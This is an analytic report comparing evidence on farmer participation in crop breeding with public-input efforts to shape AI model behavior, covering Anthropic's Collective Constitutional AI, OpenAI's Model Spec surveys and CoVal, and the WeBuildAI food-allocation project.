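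The 2008 analysis found no significant yield trend in Portugal from either kind of selection, while the 2017 paper detected an increase under farmer selection only. The 2008 estimates make these findings easier to reconcile. The farmer's maize was gaining an estimated 0.024 tonnes per hectare a year, from a starting yield of about 7.1 tonnes. The standard error was 0.020, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight decline to a gain of about 0.07 tonnes a year, and the analysis did not rule out a gain. Even in that analysis, yields differed significantly among the farmer's cycles at Lousada, one of the trial sites.

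The yield of the breeder's maize, meanwhile, was falling by an estimated 0.060 tonnes a year. This decline narrowly missed statistical significance, with only the original population and three cycles to compare. The later result agrees in direction with the earlier estimates. If the 2008 figure for the farmer is about right, 20 years of selection added roughly half a tonne per hectare, or 7%. It remains unclear whether that gain is due to the farmer or to mass selection.

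### Beans in Rwanda: farmers selecting on the station

If farmers can choose well on a research station, a better location can't explain their success. Researchers in Rwanda began having farmers choose beans this way in 1988. Sperling (1996), in *Results, methods and institutional issues in participatory selection*, explains that the national program had normally shown farmers two to five varieties, at the end of a process that began with about 200. Yet a Rwandan farmer might test 75 to 100 varieties in her lifetime. The researchers invited local bean experts, mostly older women, to evaluate 15 varieties in station trials over two to four seasons. The experts then grew their choices at home, next to their usual bean mixtures.

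Sperling reports that the experts' bush beans out-yielded their own mixtures by averages of up to 38%. The breeders' selections in the same region showed negative or insignificant average changes. Over two years farmers adopted 21 varieties, as many as the national program had released in the previous 25 years.

The 38% is the best result of four seasons. Ceccarelli's review gives the others as 3.9%, 12.9% and 33.4%, and only the two largest gains were statistically significant. Farmers' choices beat the local mixture in 64% to 89% of the trials, depending on the season. The breeders' choices did so in about half, with average gains of 2.6% to 7.6%. (These figures are kinder to the breeders than Sperling's, probably because they cover the whole country.)

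The two sets of trials took place in different seasons. The breeders' varieties went through 539 trials in 1987 and 1988, and the farmers' through 84 in 1989 and 1990. Comparing each variety with the local mixture removes some of the effect of the weather, but a new variety's advantage can also vary with the weather, as the farmers' range of 3.9% to 38% suggests.

The farmers also had an easier task in one respect, because each expert farmer was choosing a few beans for her own plot, while the breeders needed varieties that would do well across a region. A breeder who visited one hillside and chose beans just for it might also have done better.

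Still, according to Sperling, Loevinsohn and Ntabomvura (1993), in *Rethinking the Farmer's Role in Plant Breeding*, the experts used yield on the station as only one of several clues to how a bean would perform under the harsher conditions at home. They also considered, for example, whether it would grow well among bananas. In terms of the formula, they were probably selecting on a combination of traits with a higher genetic correlation with home yield than station yield alone.

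The farmers' judgments were also reasonably consistent. In one test, a group of farmers scored 16 varieties in six repeated plots. Their scores agreed for the clearly good and clearly bad yielders, but less so for those in between.

The Syrian farmers had shown little of this ability on the stations, where only 11.3% of their selections were high-yielding. The Rwandan women had a reputation for choosing beans well and had several seasons to assess 15 varieties, while the Syrians were hosts for an experiment and had one season to assess 208 entries. These differences may be enough to explain the gap in results. If so, "farmers" is too broad a term for the people who did the choosing in Rwanda.

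The second phase, from 1990, supports this. Communities chose their own representatives, and the researchers were disappointed by the representatives' level of expertise. One community sent the government agronomist's sister and the wife of a local official. Farming groups also wanted different things, even when they lived within about 50 kilometers of each other. In one set of community plots, only five of the 19 bush beans were chosen by every group. The researchers also planned a controlled comparison with the normal breeding sequence and scheduled trials of both programs' varieties for 1994, but the genocide began that April.

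### How much to credit to the farmers

The Syrian experiment is the best evidence of what the farmers themselves contributed, because they and the breeder judged the same entries in the same places. But it compared nine farmers with only one breeder. On the stations, the farmers between them kept 61% of the entries and the breeder kept 34%, even though each farmer was stricter than the breeder. Ceccarelli attributes this partly to differences between individual farmers. Nine breeders would presumably have disagreed too, and with only one we can't tell whether that breeder's choices were typical of the profession.

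In a fairer test, several farmers and several breeders would each select the same number of plants from the same field, at the same time and by the same method. Researchers would then grow all the selections side by side the next season. If the farmers' plants still differed consistently from the breeders', the farmers' judgment would be the likely reason.

That judgment would still combine what farmers want with what they know. A farmer who keeps tall barley in a dry field may want more straw for the sheep, or may have noticed that taller lines cope better with drought. Breeders can learn either from farmers. Dawson and colleagues report that breeders working in very dry areas learned to select for straw after observing what farmers there wanted. After that, comparing the breeders' choices with the farmers' will underestimate the farmers' influence, because the breeders' choices already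 reflect some of it.

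## What farmers' judgments add, and when asking them is enough

Farmers' choices can reflect taste or knowledge. If farmers want more straw, a breeder can find that out once and select for it from then on. Knowledge of how plants cope with drought is harder to pass on, because farmers may not be able to put it into words. A breeder can look for such knowledge by checking whether farmers' scores predict something their tastes can't affect, such as the weight of grain from plants they have never seen. Researchers have tried this with durum wheat in Ethiopia.

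### Liking as a measurable trait

In 2012, 60 farmers at two sites in the Ethiopian highlands, half of them women, judged 400 wheats, nearly all landraces, in unlabeled plots (Mancini, Kidane and colleagues, 2017, *Joining smallholder farmers' traditional knowledge with metric traits to select better varieties*). So that no one could copy, each farmer secretly picked out one to five seeds as a score, and the whole group opened their hands at the same moment. They scored earliness, side shoots and the look of the spike, then gave each plot a single score for how good it was overall, called the farmer's overall appreciation. Breeders can treat this last score as a trait and calculate its heritability, which is high when the scores depend more on the wheat than on the plot or the judge's mood.

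In *Genomics-driven breeding for local adaptation of durum wheat*, Gesesse, Nigir and colleagues (2023) estimated heritability for 1,200 new lines, most of them descended from crosses between Ethiopian landraces and a modern variety. The study covered 10,400 plots, and new groups of farmers scored the lines at three sites. The farmers' overall appreciation of a line was about as repeatable as its grain yield, with a heritability of 0.45 against 0.49.

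Consistent scores could still have reflected only taste. Someone who scored wheat purely on seed color would be very consistent, but the scores might be unrelated to the harvest. Agreement between farmers could also reflect shared taste. Kidane, Mancini and colleagues (2017), in *Genome Wide Association Study to Identify the Genetic Base*, compared the 2012 scores from the two sites, where separate groups had judged the same 400 wheats. The correlation between sites was 0.585 for men's overall scores, 0.434 for women's, and 0.424 for yield. One landrace was among the top five durum wheats for men and women at both sites, although it ranked only 31st for yield. The farmers evidently liked something about it besides the amount of grain, but we can't tell from their agreement whether that quality was useful.

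### Predicting a harvest from opinions

The stronger test uses genomic prediction. Researchers read thousands of DNA markers in a set of plants and fit a model relating the markers to a trait. They can then predict the trait in other plants from their DNA alone. The model's accuracy is the correlation between its predictions and later measurements.

Gesesse and colleagues trained one model on the yields of the 400 older wheats and another on the farmers' scores for them, then used both to predict the yields of the 1,200 new lines. The model trained on yield had no positive accuracy when the sites were combined, while the model trained on farmers' scores had an accuracy of 0.09. When the models were trained on the new lines and used to predict the yields of the older wheats, accuracy was 0.11 for the model trained on scores and 0.02 for the model trained on yield.

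Farmers' scores predicted yield better than measured yields did, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in yield. A breeder who kept the top 5% of lines would gain about 2.06 standard deviations with a perfect predictor, but only about 0.19 (2.06 × 0.09) with this one. At Kulumsa, the most productive of the three sites, predictions based on the older wheats correlated negatively with the new wheats' yields, though less strongly when the model was trained on farmers' scores.

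Gesesse and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of farmers' scores. Farmers may respond to visible parts of yield, such as the size of the spike, that are more heritable than yield itself. In that case, a breeder could measure those parts and combine them into an index instead of asking farmers. Or farmers may draw on many past seasons to judge how a plant will do in an average year, which a couple of seasons of weighing can't show. Lines that scored high at Geregera, the harshest site, also tended to have steadier yields across sites, which fits the second explanation. But farmers there favored early plants, and earliness is easy to measure, so this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

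Vincourt and Carolo (2018), in *Alternative breeding processes*, had already criticized the earlier Ethiopian work because farmers' overall scores correlated only weakly with yield, at 0.32 to 0.53. They concluded that participatory breeding must aim for varieties that a community is comfortable with rather than for efficiency. The weak correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a score that matched yield perfectly would add no information beyond what weighing the harvest provides. The later predictions are a better test, and they show a small advantage for the farmers.

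These comparisons measured that advantage only against weighed grain. Nobody trained a model on breeders' overall scores for the same plots. An experienced breeder who walked past all 400 wheats and scored them from one to five might have predicted the next population just as well.

### The trial on 1,165 farms

In *Data-driven decentralized breeding increases prediction accuracy in a challenging crop production environment* (2021), de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues moved the testing onto farms. Over three seasons, 1,165 farmers each planted four small plots, three with wheats drawn at random from a larger set and one with an improved variety. The farmers ranked the four from best to worst, and technicians weighed the grain.

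The researchers then compared two models for predicting the results. One used DNA markers and scores or yields from the two research sites. The other used DNA markers, local night temperatures and results from the farms, and the researchers tested it on seasons left out of its training. They measured accuracy with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 when a model orders pairs of wheats no better than chance and 1 when it orders every pair correctly.

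| Season | Appreciation, station model | Appreciation, farm model | Yield, station model | Yield, farm model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (179 farms) | 0.134 | 0.270 | −0.012 | 0.160 |
| 2014 (651 farms) | 0.105 | 0.276 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| 2015 (335 farms) | 0.183 | 0.203 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Weighted average | 0.141 | 0.251 | 0.046 | 0.109 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.141 means ordering about 57% of pairs correctly, and 0.251 means about 63%. For yield, tau rose from 0.046 to 0.109, which means going from about 52% of pairs correct to about 55%. In 2014, the season with the most farms, the farm model was hardly any better at predicting yield.

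This rise doesn't measure the value of farmers' judgment, because both models of appreciation used farmers' scores. The models differed in where their data came from, how much data they had, which statistical method the researchers used and whether they took account of local temperatures. The station model was also at a disadvantage, because 38 of the 41 wheats on the farms were landraces that farmers had already picked out at the stations. With the unpopular landraces gone, there were smaller differences left for station scores to predict.

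To isolate the effect of farmers' judgment, we have to compare their scores from the stations with yields from the same stations. De Sousa and colleagues also made this comparison, and found that the scores better predicted yield on the farms. This agrees with the result from the 1,200 new lines, but the two results aren't fully independent, because both rely on scores the same 60 farmers gave in 2012. The prediction from the new lines back to the old ones, with accuracies of 0.11 and 0.02, is a useful check because it uses scores from other farmers.

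AI developers could run a similar test. They would train one model on users' ratings and another on the laboratory's usual measure of quality, then see which better predicts an outcome that the ratings can't influence, such as whether the tax office accepts a form.

### Which farmers

So far, this report has treated the farmers as one averaged group. Before the scoring in 2012, Mancini and colleagues asked men and women at each site to rank the traits they look for in wheat. Each of the four groups put a different trait first: yield, drought resistance, disease resistance or earliness. One of the groups ranked yield seventh.

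The scores for the new lines also varied by location. At Geregera, where drought often cuts the season short, farmers favored early lines and didn't prioritize yield. At Kulumsa, they favored high yields and plenty of plant matter. At Adet, both men and women judged lines by plant height and preferred short spikes, but only the men also favored early flowering. As a result, one family of lines deserved priority at Geregera and Adet but not at Kulumsa, and a single national ranking would have hidden this difference.

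Men's scores for the new lines had a heritability of 0.54, and women's only 0.32. Gesesse and colleagues suggest that women may care more about what happens after the harvest, which nobody can see in a field near flowering time, or that members of a group may have disagreed with each other. So the women weren't necessarily worse judges. Disagreement alone could produce a low figure, even if each woman scored consistently. If half the women wanted tall plants for thatch and half wanted short plants that won't fall over, their average score would barely differ between tall and short lines.

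Despite these differences, the rankings overlapped more than chance would predict. Of the 50 wheats ranked highest at each site in 2012, 20 were the same, compared with about six expected by chance. Men and women had 26 lines in common among their top 5% of the 1,200 new lines, compared with about three expected by chance.

Evidence from other crops is broad but not very systematic. *Gender and Farmer Preferences for Varietal Traits*, a review summarized by the Excellence in Breeding platform of the CGIAR agricultural research centers, found 39 papers that reported women's preferences, but none focused mainly on gender differences. Women more often mentioned traits that protect the family's food supply, such as early maturity and pest resistance, while men more often mentioned high yields and low labor requirements.

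Some of these differences come from the land. In West Africa, women often grow sorghum on fields they receive at the end of the rotation, when the soil is poor, and they have no manure to improve it. They prefer early, tall varieties, which do best there. A man with the same field might well want the same sorghum. Other differences come from how men and women use the crop. Women in Ethiopia objected to high-yielding, short-strawed sorghum partly because they sell the stalks as fuel.

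Eva Weltzien, one of the reviewers, thinks separate varieties for men and women would usually cost too much, and that breeders should try to combine the traits each group wants. Tall, high-yielding sorghum might satisfy both groups. Where the traits conflict, what the breeder selects depends partly on who is on the panel, so inviting only the heads of households affects the selection even if no one notices.

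### How much farmers need to do

At the Ethiopian sites, farmers scored wheat in plots that scientists had planted, but did no breeding themselves. Kidane and colleagues report that scoring 1,200 lines with one community took two weeks of fieldwork. If farmers' judgment is valuable mainly for the information in such scores, a breeding program can get that information without handing selection over to farmers.

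Witcombe, a plant breeder who has worked extensively in India and Nepal, has made a broader version of this case. Witcombe, Joshi and colleagues (2005), in *Participatory plant breeding is better described as highly client-oriented plant breeding. I*, argue that every breeding program serves clients of some kind and that programs differ in how closely they do it. A program can get closer by identifying its clients, choosing parent plants that suit them, selecting in conditions like theirs and testing the products with them. On this view, participation is just one means of achieving client orientation. (Commercial breeders could say that they have done this all along, and Sperling, Ashby and colleagues (2001), in *A framework for analyzing participatory plant breeding approaches and results*, note that some people have argued exactly that.)

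A client-oriented program makes only a few carefully chosen crosses and grows large numbers of their descendants. Research Into Use's *Client-orientated breeding is quick, cheap and effective*, a profile written by the method's developers, adds that people who will eat or sell the grain test its quality before the program pays for yield trials. When yield trials come first, as they usually do, a variety can pass years of them before anyone finds out that it cooks badly.

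The dispute is mostly about the early generations after a cross, when the plants still vary genetically. *Participatory plant breeding is better described as highly client-oriented plant breeding. II* (Witcombe, Gyawali and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two main ways for farmers to take part at this stage. In collaborative participation, farmers grow the plants and select among them in their own fields. In consultative participation, they evaluate plants that scientists have grown. A program may also pay farmers for slow work, such as picking out aromatic rice plants.

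Witcombe and colleagues consider farmers' selection at this stage optional, especially when a program has done a sound market survey or has learned from farmers' tests of existing varieties. They describe five circumstances in which it is desirable or essential:

- The market has failed, so nobody has an incentive to breed the variety unless farmers help.
- Farmers can do the work more cheaply, given the institute's resources.
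- Grain quality matters and depends on things that a laboratory can't easily measure.
- The breeders want to learn farmers' criteria in more detail.
- The program aims to empower farmers.

Among the reasons for involving farmers, only grain quality and the wish to learn their criteria directly concern judgments that breeders lack. Market failure and cost would be reasons to share the work even if farmers and breeders chose identical plants, and empowerment is a goal in itself.

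A market survey may be a poor substitute for having farmers score real plants. In the 2012 discussions, three of the four groups named earliness as their first or second priority, but it had little or no bearing on their overall appreciation when the same farmers scored the wheat. Mancini and colleagues suggest that after several years of erratic rain, the farmers saw earliness as a condition for getting any harvest, separate from the quality of the wheat. A breeder who relied only on the farmers' stated priorities would have put too much weight on earliness, at least as a guide to what farmers would like. The breeder would still have needed those priorities, because the scores alone might have led to the release of a well-liked wheat that ripened after the rains had stopped.

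### More and less intensive methods compared

Two rice varieties from eastern India support the view that consultation can be enough. *Collaborative and consultative participatory plant breeding of rice for the rainfed uplands* (Virk, Singh and colleagues, 2003) describes how both came from a single cross. Farmers selected Ashoka 200F in their own fields and chose Ashoka 228 from plants in researchers' plots. Both won official release and yielded significantly more than the comparison varieties. One variety from each method is too few to show that the methods are equally good, and the paper doesn't report any variety that breeders selected from the same cross without farmers.

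A rice program in Nepal did make that comparison, and the farmers' selections did better. According to *Collaborative breeding with farmers can be effective* (2007), farmers grew large, genetically mixed populations and selected within them, often for several generations. In later trials, the resulting varieties were more popular with farmers than others that breeders had selected from the same mixture, and had a better combination of yield and ripening time. This is good evidence that farmers can improve on what breeders get from the same plants. However, the breeders selected later, and having many farmers select at once may have given the program more good candidates to choose from.

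Intensive methods seem to add less for finished varieties. Researchers in Nepal tested new rice in 18 villages in 1997 and 1998. They used formal surveys and close supervision in some villages, and little more than seed and informal conversations in others. Both methods identified the same varieties. The intensive method gave better information about why farmers liked or rejected a variety, and the informal one cost much less.

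The largest randomized comparison involved bean growers in the area where Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador meet. In *Group-based and citizen science on-farm variety selection approaches for bean growers*, Occelli, Sellare and colleagues (2024) assigned 140 villages, with 1,978 households, to an intensive method, a lighter one or neither. In the intensive villages, groups of farmers evaluated 19 varieties on a shared plot, with six meetings, repeated field visits and training. In the lighter version, which cost 28% less, each farmer tried three of the 19 at home. Farmers in both programs could then ask for seed of a variety they liked.

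Three years later, 18% of the households assigned to the intensive method and 20% of those assigned to the lighter one were still growing the variety they had received. Dropout was 32% in the intensive program and 17% in the lighter one. The intensive groups did have better yields, and less hunger than neighbors who hadn't taken part, but Occelli and colleagues attribute this mostly to the training and the contact with experts. The meetings seem to have improved how farmers grew beans without making them more likely to keep the new variety.

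The experiment can't show what asking farmers added, because both methods asked for their opinion. Households in the comparison group received no seed, so we don't know how many would have kept growing a variety that breeders had picked for them.

### Released, approved and adopted

Ceccarelli disagrees with making farmers' selection optional. One of his arguments concerns time. In a conventional program, five or six years typically pass between a variety's release and its wide adoption, and meanwhile prices, subsidies and farmers' priorities can change. A survey done at the start may be out of date by the end, whereas farmers who select every season can adjust as they go. His other main argument is that official release is a poor guide to what farmers will plant:

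| Crop and country | Varieties released | Varieties adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, India | 525 | 2 |
| Barley, Algeria | 16 | 2 |
| Barley, Syria | 8 | 2 |

Algerian farmers adopted only the two barleys that were purified versions of landraces, and none of the other 14 varieties. Official testing also makes the opposite mistake of rejecting varieties that farmers want. In Syria, it rejected three barleys that dryland farmers later grew on areas of 10,000 to 50,000 hectares.

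These figures are strong evidence against conventional release systems, but they don't show that farmers have to do the selecting. Witcombe could cite them too, and the Indian rice figure comes from a 1996 paper of his. A program that surveyed its clients, selected in realistic conditions and tested grain with cooks might also have avoided releasing hundreds of varieties that nobody wanted.

Both camps agree that adoption is the result to look at. Approval is easy to give, especially when a visiting researcher has brought free seed. In *Participatory crop improvement in Eastern India*, an impact assessment of the Ashoka rice varieties, about 97% of farmers surveyed in 2002 said they would grow the new varieties. But growing one takes land that could have gone to something else. By the second or third year, the household has also cooked the grain, stored it and perhaps tried to sell it, and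 has learned things that no one could have scored in the field.

Adoption figures have their own biases. Farmers can't adopt a variety they can't get, and Ceccarelli acknowledges that this often explains why improved varieties fail to spread. In the bean experiment, the intensive program was better at delivering the variety people had asked for. This made its adoption rate look higher among farmers the projects had reached, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for delivery. Projects can also discourage farmers from passing seed on. In the Nepali rice trials, seed spread more between farmers in the villages with less supervision, probably because farmers in the other villages expected the project to bring more.

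Promotion also affects adoption. *Highly client-oriented breeding* (Virk, Bourai and colleagues, 2005) reports that government agencies and charities were multiplying seed of the new Indian rice to meet high demand. The demand may have been entirely real, but most of the forgotten varieties in India's list of 525 probably never had such help. To credit the difference in adoption to farmers' involvement, we would need to compare the new rice with conventional varieties that were distributed equally well.

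Participatory programs can also define adoption generously, often counting a variety as adopted much earlier than conventional programs do. Ceccarelli reports that by 2011 Syrian farmers had named and adopted 93 barley varieties from the participatory program, compared with two from the official program. But in Ceccarelli's scheme, initial adoption starts when farmers name their favorites, multiply the seed and begin selling it outside the group. Belay (2009), in *Does client-oriented plant breeding work?*, complained that projects tended to report success by counting farmer-selected plants or by giving variety names to material that had never passed official release. Belay found that adoption of this material was limited or poorly documented, and counted only four released varieties, in rice and tef.

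Published results may also be better than typical ones. Ceccarelli and Grando, in *Participatory plant breeding: Who did it, who does it and where?*, found 254 publications covering 69 countries and 47 crops. They see no obvious technical obstacle to wider use and blame institutions' reluctance to accept the change participation requires. They may be right, but a literature search can't find projects that failed before anyone wrote about them, and people who ran the programs wrote many of the favorable papers.

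Adoption is more convincing evidence of a variety's merit when the farmers had no part in breeding it. Farmers who helped choose a variety may stay loyal to it for that reason, much as people may accept an AI system's decisions more readily after being consulted. Witcombe and colleagues report that farmers in Bangladesh quickly took up rice from the client-oriented program in Nepal. These farmers had tested the finished varieties but hadn't helped breed them, so pride in their own work can't explain the rice's popularity. A randomized trial could go further by offering such farmers either a variety selected by breeders alone or one selected with farmers, without telling them which, and making seed of both equally available.

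## Letting affected people set the goal

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave, and both have changed their written rules in response. Those changes matter only if the trained models change too.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, which its staff originally wrote. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried having the public write one. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted too much spam. The sample therefore left out people who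 are affected by AI but pay it little attention.

The participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After about 30 votes, they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that no constitution could fulfill, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

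To choose among these, they used a rule meant to stop a majority from simply outvoting a minority. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

score = P(a member of group A agrees) × P(a member of group B agrees)

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement supported by 99% of one group and 40% of the other would score about 0.40 and fail, however large the enthusiastic group was. Even 90% and 80% support would score only 0.72, just below the cut-off. The rule favors statements that hardly anyone objects to, and the 75 principles in the final document include choosing the response that is "most friendly" or "more convenient".

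By the researchers' count, the public constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on answers that are easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also mostly described behavior to encourage, while Anthropic's focused on behavior to avoid. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures. The public constitution has none, although one of the starting statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives. People in other countries, who also use the model, had no vote.

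### What the public's model did differently

Huang and colleagues then trained one model for each constitution, with an AI rater choosing between answers according to that constitution. Everything else was the same, including the human helpfulness ratings, the questions, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Few of the breeding experiments controlled their comparisons this closely.

On most tests the two models were hard to tell apart:

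| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores predict how often one model will beat another. A model with a 22-point lead should win about 53% of the time, so even the largest difference here is small. It is also unclear which model the difference favors, because the score is called harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its results table. The judges were hired raters, not the people who had written the principles.

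The models did differ on social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the given information can't settle a question. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

On politics, both models' answers were closer to those of liberal Americans than to those of conservatives, and the choice of constitution made no measurable difference to that. But the public's model resembled every political group two to three percentage points less than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. That can still fit what the participants wanted, since they had asked for a balanced chatbot, and people can want that without wanting one that shares their views.

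Some of the clearest contrasts between the two models came from individual conversations. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other refused to answer. The researchers chose such questions after reading both constitutions, hoping to bring out differences, so the examples show how the models can differ, but not how often they do.

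Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so we can't tell how much of the gap in bias comes from participation and how much is noise. Two models trained on the same constitution with different random seeds would also differ somewhat. The gap is in the same direction in nine categories, which is encouraging, but each model's nine scores aren't independent of one another.

Even if the gap is real, it might come from how the document was put together. The researchers merged repeated ideas in the public constitution, whereas Anthropic's uses the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic's staff could have removed the repetition and phrased their principles more positively without consulting anyone. A third model, trained on a new constitution that staff wrote in the public one's format, would have helped separate the effect of the public's ideas from the effect of the editing.

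When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that it had added one of the public's principles from this project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The announcement didn't compare Claude with and without the new principle.

### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had influenced some of the wording of its specification, the Model Spec, by early 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August, a survey of over 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English.

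These participants never read the Model Spec. Each of them saw between five and 20 chatbot requests, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response, then ranked four possible answers to each and explained the rankings. Ranking answers has an advantage over voting on principles, because nearly everyone favors honesty in general, but that support can weaken when they see what it involves in a particular case. The Ethiopian wheat farmers had likewise named earliness as a priority and then mostly ignored it when scoring real plants.

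To compare the participants' views with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same four answers according to that document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is a less direct measure of support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings might have matched people's nearly as often without the document. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement falls.

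OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, an AI model suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to agreeing with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked them against people's written explanations. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as the importance participants placed on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, deferred others and rejected some. It didn't take the final wording back to the participants.

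OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the project, gives the wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new rule allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the new wording by October.

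This edit may not have required anything new of the model. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already had an example in which a user requests a persuasive speech in favor of a candidate, and the correct response was to write it. A model that followed that example would also have satisfied the October rule. OpenAI distinguishes between clarifying a principle and changing one, and this edit looks like a clarification.

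The treatment of political persuasion also changed in another way between the two versions. Both include an example in which a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In April the recommended response was a bare refusal, and in October it was a refusal with an explanation and an offer to draft a letter that isn't personally targeted. If the model followed the new recommendation, its behavior would visibly change. But comparing the versions doesn't show who caused the revision, which may have come from OpenAI's separate work on making refusals more helpful.

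Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI declined because this could enable large-scale manipulation. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI lists this change as deferred until OpenAI has done more research and developed safeguards. But the April Model Spec had already reported that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and that OpenAI was exploring one. If OpenAI eventually allows erotica, the survey will deserve about as much credit as the 2003 farmer trials deserve for Quncho's white seeds, and earlier requests from users may deserve more credit than the survey.

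### The participants' own criteria

Besides ranking answers, survey participants used a scale from −10 to 10 to rate criteria for what a good answer to each request should do or avoid, and they could write their own. The criteria are more useful than the rankings for measuring behavior. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 of them, covering 986 requests. For a request about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides.

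The criteria were published in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, they require the model both to leave out religious commentary and to explain the Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that are supposed to be compatible, so it tends to reflect the majority's views. Even these can be awkward to combine. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the core criteria call for the model to avoid expressing opinions and also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

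In the full version, a criterion's weight in an answer's score depends on how many people rated it:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, its weight is 6 × 2 = 12. If one person gives it a 6, its weight is 6. It makes sense to trust a rating more when more people contributed to it. But participants saw only OpenAI's prepared criteria, not each other's, so each criterion a participant wrote had just one rater. At equal ratings, OpenAI's suggestions counted for about twice as much as participants' own ideas, though people may well have rated their own ideas higher.

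Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests, with 982 people, some of whom were new to the project. When two answers had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the group's overall ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order.

The researchers then scored several models from the GPT-5 family. All of them met more than half of the core criteria on average, and the versions that reason at length before answering did better than the chat versions. An internal version that complies with harmful requests more often scored lowest. Unlike the August survey, these scores measure models' behavior against what participants said they wanted. But they only show how well existing models fit the criteria, not whether the public's input changed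 how any of them behaved.

### From a changed document to a changed model

When OpenAI set up its Collective Alignment team, it said the aim was to use outside input to train models and shape their behavior. The August 2025 project changed the Model Spec, but OpenAI didn't report a before-and-after test of whether those edits changed a model.

An edit to the Model Spec does not necessarily change how the models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of what the models do. Training may lag behind an edit or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. A model can also learn the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Different kinds of behavior also need different training, so no single method teaches a model the whole document.

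With that post, OpenAI released a set of tests that cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, and reported that newer models comply better than older ones. It believes most of this improvement is genuine, but notes that older models are at a slight disadvantage because the tests apply newer rules. Rising compliance doesn't show whether the public had any effect, because a model could follow the document more closely even if the public had contributed nothing to it. And when OpenAI finds a mismatch, it may edit the document instead of fixing the model, so compliance can improve without any change in the model.

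A developer could test a public edit much as Huang and colleagues tested a whole constitution, by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the specification includes the edit. Both copies would answer requests that the edit should affect, and people who hadn't helped to write it would score the answers without knowing which copy produced them. The participants' criteria in CoVal would be a good starting point for the scoring. Because training runs vary, the developer would want several copies of each kind, which could be expensive for a large model but is feasible for a small one.

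### When the system does only one job

A general chatbot has so many uses that nobody can foresee how a principle such as "be fair" will affect all of them. But some systems make only one kind of decision, based on a handful of factors. Their goal may be a short formula, and anyone who changes a weight in it directly changes the system.

WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, did this for a food charity in Pittsburgh. The charity sends volunteers to collect surplus food and decides which organization receives each donation. A nearby recipient shortens the volunteer's drive, but one farther away may serve poorer people. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the charity's staff each built a small model of how they would decide, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each donation, everyone's model ranked the recipients, and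 the system combined the rankings by vote.

The participants could look at their own model and correct it if it didn't match what they believed, which nobody can do with a constitution of 75 principles. The researchers also ran the finished system on past donations and found that it distributed food more fairly than the charity had. The charity learned from the work that its staff had been making inconsistent decisions, so some of the improvement may have come from consistency, which any clear rule would have provided.

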